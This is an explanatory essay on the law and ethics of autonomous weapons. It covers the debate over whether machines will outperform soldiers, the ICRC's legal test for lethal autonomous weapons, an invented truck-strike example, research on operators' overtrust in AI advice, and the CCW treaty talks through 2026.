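Heller thinks machines will eventually outperform human soldiers. He argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear. Under pressure, real people rely on fast, intuitive, error-prone thinking. In one experiment he cites, trained naval officers assessed the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. They gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions, and experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

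Heller also reworks a scenario from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. He accepts that, if the guns look real, a human would be better than a machine at recognising a game. But he then supposes that the soldier has not slept for thirty-six hours and has recently watched a friend die, and that the boys are fifteen. That soldier might well shoot, because a person who is able to judge may not use that ability.

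For this reason Heller opposes requiring operators to control weapons during combat. He prefers "meaningful human certification", in which people decide beforehand what the weapon may lawfully attack and whether it can do so at least as well as soldiers. In his view, the people who decide what the weapon will target have made the decision to kill. The ICRC, by contrast, wrote that such weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with machine processes. Heller trusts an early decision because the person has time to think, while the ICRC worries that the facts will change afterwards. Deciding calmly in advance is more useful when the facts are stable, as they often are at sea, than in a town where civilians come and go.

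Heller's critics responded in a 2025 symposium, where Schwarz and Renic called the belief that machines will morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith" and examined the evidence for it. Heller's figure of 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects came from a company's own material about a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods. His figure of nearly 95% for recognising guns came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is much evidence of how a system would perform on a battlefield, where people hide and try to deceive sensors.

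Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objected to comparing humans with autonomous weapons. Armies increasingly combine people and software, so it is hard to separate human errors from machine errors, and there are no clear statistics on human targeting errors to use as a benchmark. She also argued that distinction and proportionality require contextual judgement as well as the ability to recognise objects.

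Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered that the comparison is empirical and should be made separately for each kind of combat. Machines might do better fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in dense cities. He put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. A state without reliable figures on its own soldiers' errors would struggle to meet that burden.

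If a state proved that an autonomous gun killed fewer civilians than guns aimed by soldiers in the same conditions, the ICRC's comparison would favour the autonomous gun, because the comparison is based on consequences. Heller goes further and argues that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians would oblige the state to use the autonomous gun.

The ICRC could reply that the law applies to each attack, so a good average does not excuse an attack that nobody was able to assess. This reply has some force, but dependable evidence of low civilian harm would also help a commander foresee the results of the next attack. Such evidence would not answer the ethical objection to targeting people, which does not depend on the number of deaths. Anyone who relies on that objection must accept that more civilians might die so that a human makes the decision, which Heller considers ethically problematic.

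### How governments and experts responded in 2021

Experts expected the ICRC's change of position to influence governments. In Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, Paul Scharre of the think tank Center for a New American Security predicted that many states would be guided by it. He also expected disputes over what "unpredictable" meant and what kinds of human involvement the rules would require. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the University of the Federal Armed Forces in Munich, called the announcement "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC had greatly influenced the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

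Campaigners welcomed the combination of bans and limits. In *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, an editorial for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Moyes (2021) wrote that many states had moved towards the same structure in June, though they disagreed about whether the rules should be binding. According to his later analysis, by August groups that included Costa Rica and Brazil wanted new law. France and Germany preferred a political agreement and did not support a ban on weapons that target people. Britain, India, Russia and the United States rejected any new law.

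Most CCW members nevertheless called for a binding instrument at the September–October meeting, while a minority considered existing law sufficient, according to Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021). The ICRC's specific proposals were more divisive. Bruun reports that Argentina, Palestine and the Philippines favoured allowing autonomous weapons to target military objects but not people, while France, the Netherlands and Switzerland doubted that this was legally feasible. Most delegations also wanted to adopt "human control" as the standard, but Canada, Israel and the United States opposed this.

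Because the CCW decides by consensus, the majority could not impose a treaty or a standard. At their review conference that December, the members agreed that the experts would meet for ten more days in 2022 to consider proposals, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*.

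## 2022 to 2026: a detailed legal test and the treaty talks

The 2021 position gave states a list of limits but only briefly explained the law behind them. The ICRC explained its legal reasoning more fully in its October 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons and IHL. A new edition, dated December 2025 and posted online in March 2026, opens with a summary of the argument. The ICRC writes that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful, and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

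The paper turns that principle into a test a commander could apply before switching on a weapon. The ICRC first had to define "attack", because most of the relevant rules apply to attacks and lawyers disagree about how to count them when a machine strikes by itself.

### When an attack begins

Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is any act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. A rifle shot easily fits this definition, since the soldier aims and fires and the violence follows at once. With an autonomous weapon, hours may pass between the last human act and the first explosion, and one activation may lead to a dozen explosions or none. Lawyers disagree about whether each strike is a separate attack or the whole operation is one, and about whether an attack begins when a person activates the weapon or only when something triggers it.

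The ICRC answers that each engagement of a person or object is an attack, and that the attack begins when the weapon is activated. A slightly odd result is that a weapon that hits six vehicles in an afternoon has carried out six attacks that all began at the same moment, before anyone knew how many there would be.

The ICRC gives two reasons. First, by definition nobody has to intervene after activation, so activation is the last point at which a person can be sure of making the assessments that IHL requires. Second, mine law works the same way, since the 1996 protocol applies several of its rules when a soldier lays the mine rather than when someone steps on it. The second reason is stronger because states agreed to that protocol, while the first will persuade only those who already accept that a person must assess each attack.

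The rival answers would make a commander's task easier. If an attack began only when a truck triggered the sensor, a commander could argue that some duties did not yet apply at activation, and no person would be making decisions by the time they did. If the whole operation were one attack, the commander could add up its expected benefits and harms and judge the total. Under the ICRC's view, neither argument works, because every attack begins with a human decision and each strike must be lawful.

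### Every possible strike

Users of an autonomous weapon do not know which strikes will happen, so the ICRC says they must judge in advance all the strikes that could happen. They must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with IHL, whoever or whatever triggers them, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

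The ICRC also writes that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". On that reading, a commander must know what kinds of thing could set the weapon off and have good reason to think that each would be a lawful target, but need not rule out freak accidents. No weapon could pass the test if it were taken literally, since any shell may fall short. The standard of reasonable certainty is close to the one in the Galić case, which depended on what a reasonably well-informed person could have expected. The ICRC does not specify how unlikely an unlawful strike must be before a commander may disregard it.

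The user also has to understand how the weapon senses its surroundings and how darkness, weather and deception affect its sensors. The ICRC compares this to precision-guided munitions, whose users need to know whether they steer by satellite signals or by laser, because an enemy can fake the signals or hide the target behind smoke. In the ICRC's view, someone who activates a weapon without knowing what besides the intended target might trigger it is carrying out an indiscriminate attack.

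### Surrender

The test is hardest to pass when the targets are people, partly because IHL has no single agreed sign of surrender. According to research that the ICRC cites, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one preparing to shoulder a weapon. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

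Civilians raise a similar problem because their protection can depend on their motives, which no sensor measures directly. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the other side becomes a lawful target for as long as the participation lasts.

The ICRC also argues from the ban on denying quarter, which prohibits conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. If an army released a swarm of anti-personnel weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury, it could expect many of them to strike people already out of the fight. Depending on the circumstances, releasing the swarm could violate the ban even if nobody ordered the killing of prisoners.

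### Proportionality and the duty to cancel

To assess proportionality, the user must estimate the civilian harm from strikes whose time and place are unknown. The estimate must include indirect harm, such as the effect on a hospital when a strike cuts its water supply. The ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on such effects, as long as the attack causes them and they are reasonably foreseeable. In a city with many pipes and power lines, a small change in where the weapon strikes could greatly change the expected harm.

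The military advantage is also uncertain. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that attackers may assess the advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this when the strikes belong to one finite operation. For example, an air force that sends loitering munitions against several radars to break an air-defence system could count what each strike contributes to that aim. Strikes by a weapon that attacks any tank it finds over a week have no such common objective, so each would need its own justification.

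In the ICRC's view, an attack is under way the whole time the weapon is searching, so the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after activation. Instructions given beforehand are therefore not enough, and a technical feature such as a self-deactivation timer does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If another feasible weapon would let someone intervene or warn civilians, the law may require the commander to use it instead.

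Much depends here on what counts as "feasible", which takes military considerations into account. An army whose radio links are jammed could argue that it has no usable weapon under human supervision. For such cases the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon. A timer can end the attack after an hour, but it cannot stop it early if a school bus arrives in the tenth minute, so without supervision the user has to rely almost entirely on the choice of place and time.

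### An invented example

In this example with invented numbers, a commander wants to use a weapon to destroy enemy supply trucks on a stretch of road. While the weapon is active, 10 enemy trucks and 200 civilian trucks will drive past. The weapon strikes 95% of the enemy trucks and 2% of the civilian ones. The first row of the table shows the expected result, and the other rows show what happens if the commander closes the road or the weapon improves. The last column assumes that the weapon's errors are independent.

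| Situation | Enemy trucks hit | Civilian trucks hit | Chance of hitting at least one civilian truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 civilian trucks, 2% error | 9.5 | 4 | 98% |
| Road closed, but 10 civilian trucks get in | 9.5 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Road closed, no civilian trucks | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 civilian trucks, 0.01% error | 9.5 | 0.02 | 2% |

Even with an error rate of 2%, about three in ten of the trucks that the weapon hits are civilian, because civilian trucks outnumber enemy trucks by twenty to one.

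The ICRC would call this attack indiscriminate. It discusses a nearly identical case, in which someone activates a weapon against troop carriers although civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" it. A proportionality argument would not justify the attack, because the weapon selected the four civilian trucks itself rather than hitting them incidentally in strikes on enemy trucks. The ICRC would count each of those four strikes as an attack on a civilian object, with no military advantage to weigh against the harm. A commander who treated the whole operation as one attack might argue that the loss of the four trucks was incidental to destroying nine or ten others.

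Suppose a human crew, choosing each target itself, would hit ten of the civilian trucks, or 5%. The ICRC's conclusion would not change, because its test concerns what this weapon can be expected to strike on this road, and a worse alternative does not make those strikes lawful. The ICRC would also judge the crew's errors differently. A crew member looks at a particular truck, and a reasonable mistake is not a violation if they did everything feasible to check it. The user of the autonomous weapon could foresee about four wrong strikes when activating it, but would have no chance to check the trucks concerned.

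This distinction is weaker than it looks, because the officer who sends out the crew can also foresee about ten wrong strikes. Heller would say that the officer should use the machine and spare six trucks. The ICRC could answer that an army with such a poor crew should not attack on this road by either method until it can identify trucks better. That answer is sound when the attack can wait, but it is little help to a commander who must stop the supplies that day.

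Keeping civilians off the road changes the result, even with the same machine. The commander would still have to make sure the road stayed closed to them for the whole period, since even ten stray trucks bring an 18% chance of a wrong strike. The enemy's trucks would also have to be purpose-built military vehicles. If the enemy had borrowed them from a haulage firm, they would be military objectives only because of their use, and the ICRC wants a treaty to forbid autonomous attacks on such targets.

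The last row of the table shows why the missing threshold matters. With an error rate of 0.01%, the chance of one wrong strike on the same open road would be 2%. It is unclear whether a commander could then be reasonably certain that every strike would be lawful, though armies accept comparable risks with other weapons.

### What better machines would change

Some of the ICRC's claims would hold no matter how good the machines became. People would still bear the legal duties, and the user would still activate the weapon without knowing exactly what it would strike. Treating activation as the start of an attack does not depend on how good the software is either.

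The argument about surrender, by contrast, depends on a claim about technology. It concerns a weapon that compares sensor readings with a generalised profile and, in the ICRC's words, "is unable to reliably interpret context". Software that could distinguish surrender from an ambush would weaken the argument. The argument about denying quarter depends on the same inability, as does much of the case for restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. A machine that could distinguish soldiers from refugees in a truck would make fewer of the errors that the ICRC fears. The ICRC's warning about systems that keep learning after activation would also lose force if engineers could reliably predict what those systems would do.

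The claim that judgements about civilians and combatants "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae" falls between these. If the ICRC means that nobody can write the rules down in advance, a system that learns from examples may avoid the problem. If it means that the law requires a person to make a value judgement, no test of accuracy could refute the claim. The paper contains both ideas and does not clearly separate them, so a government with impressive test results could claim to have answered an objection that is only partly about accuracy.

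### Software that advises

The ICRC leaves decision support systems out of the paper because they are meant to aid a person's decision. It gives advice on them in a separate 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on military AI. The ICRC accepts that such software can help people comply with IHL, for instance by gathering information on where civilians are, but holds that it must support human judgement without replacing it. Users therefore need to understand a system's limits and have the time and means to check its output.

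People may not use that opportunity even when they have it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two experiments, with 558 participants in total, to test how readily people defer to a machine. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of pictures marked as friend or foe, then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

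The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, participants still reversed their answer about 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers only about half the time. The participants were not trained operators, and they had only one glimpse, whereas a real analyst can often look again. The result is still worrying, because they deferred to an adviser that had no information.

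In the invented truck example, the same software could recommend each strike to an operator instead of firing. An operator who approved everything would hit the same four civilian trucks, but the system would no longer count as an autonomous weapon. An operator who recognised all four as civilian would still save only one or two if he or she deferred to the software as often as participants did in the second experiment. The treaty limits the ICRC wants would not cover this system, but existing law would. That law would also be easier to apply here, because the operator has a particular truck to check.

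Remote human control also does not by itself keep civilians safe. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a United Nations finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and reports that people still control such weapons remotely.

It may also be hard to distinguish advising from firing. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, considers networks in which one component spots a target, another confirms it and a third fires, and the roles change from strike to strike. In September 2026, government experts agreed on a description that depends on what a combination of weapons and components "is capable of" doing. Read literally, that description might cover a component that only supplies data.

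### The treaty talks

In 2023 the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General jointly called on states to conclude a treaty by 2026. Meanwhile, the CCW's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) was drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provided that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines", and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

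In the final negotiations the experts changed this to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey declared that the words set no standard beyond existing IHL. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC had accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiations, but asked for a ban on targeting people and for targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature.

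The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16–21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sought negotiations on a binding protocol. The transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that Russia had argued in September that IHL already applied fully and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR.

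Since any member could block a decision, countries at the UN talks agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. They postponed the choice between binding and voluntary rules. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and renewed its call for binding law.
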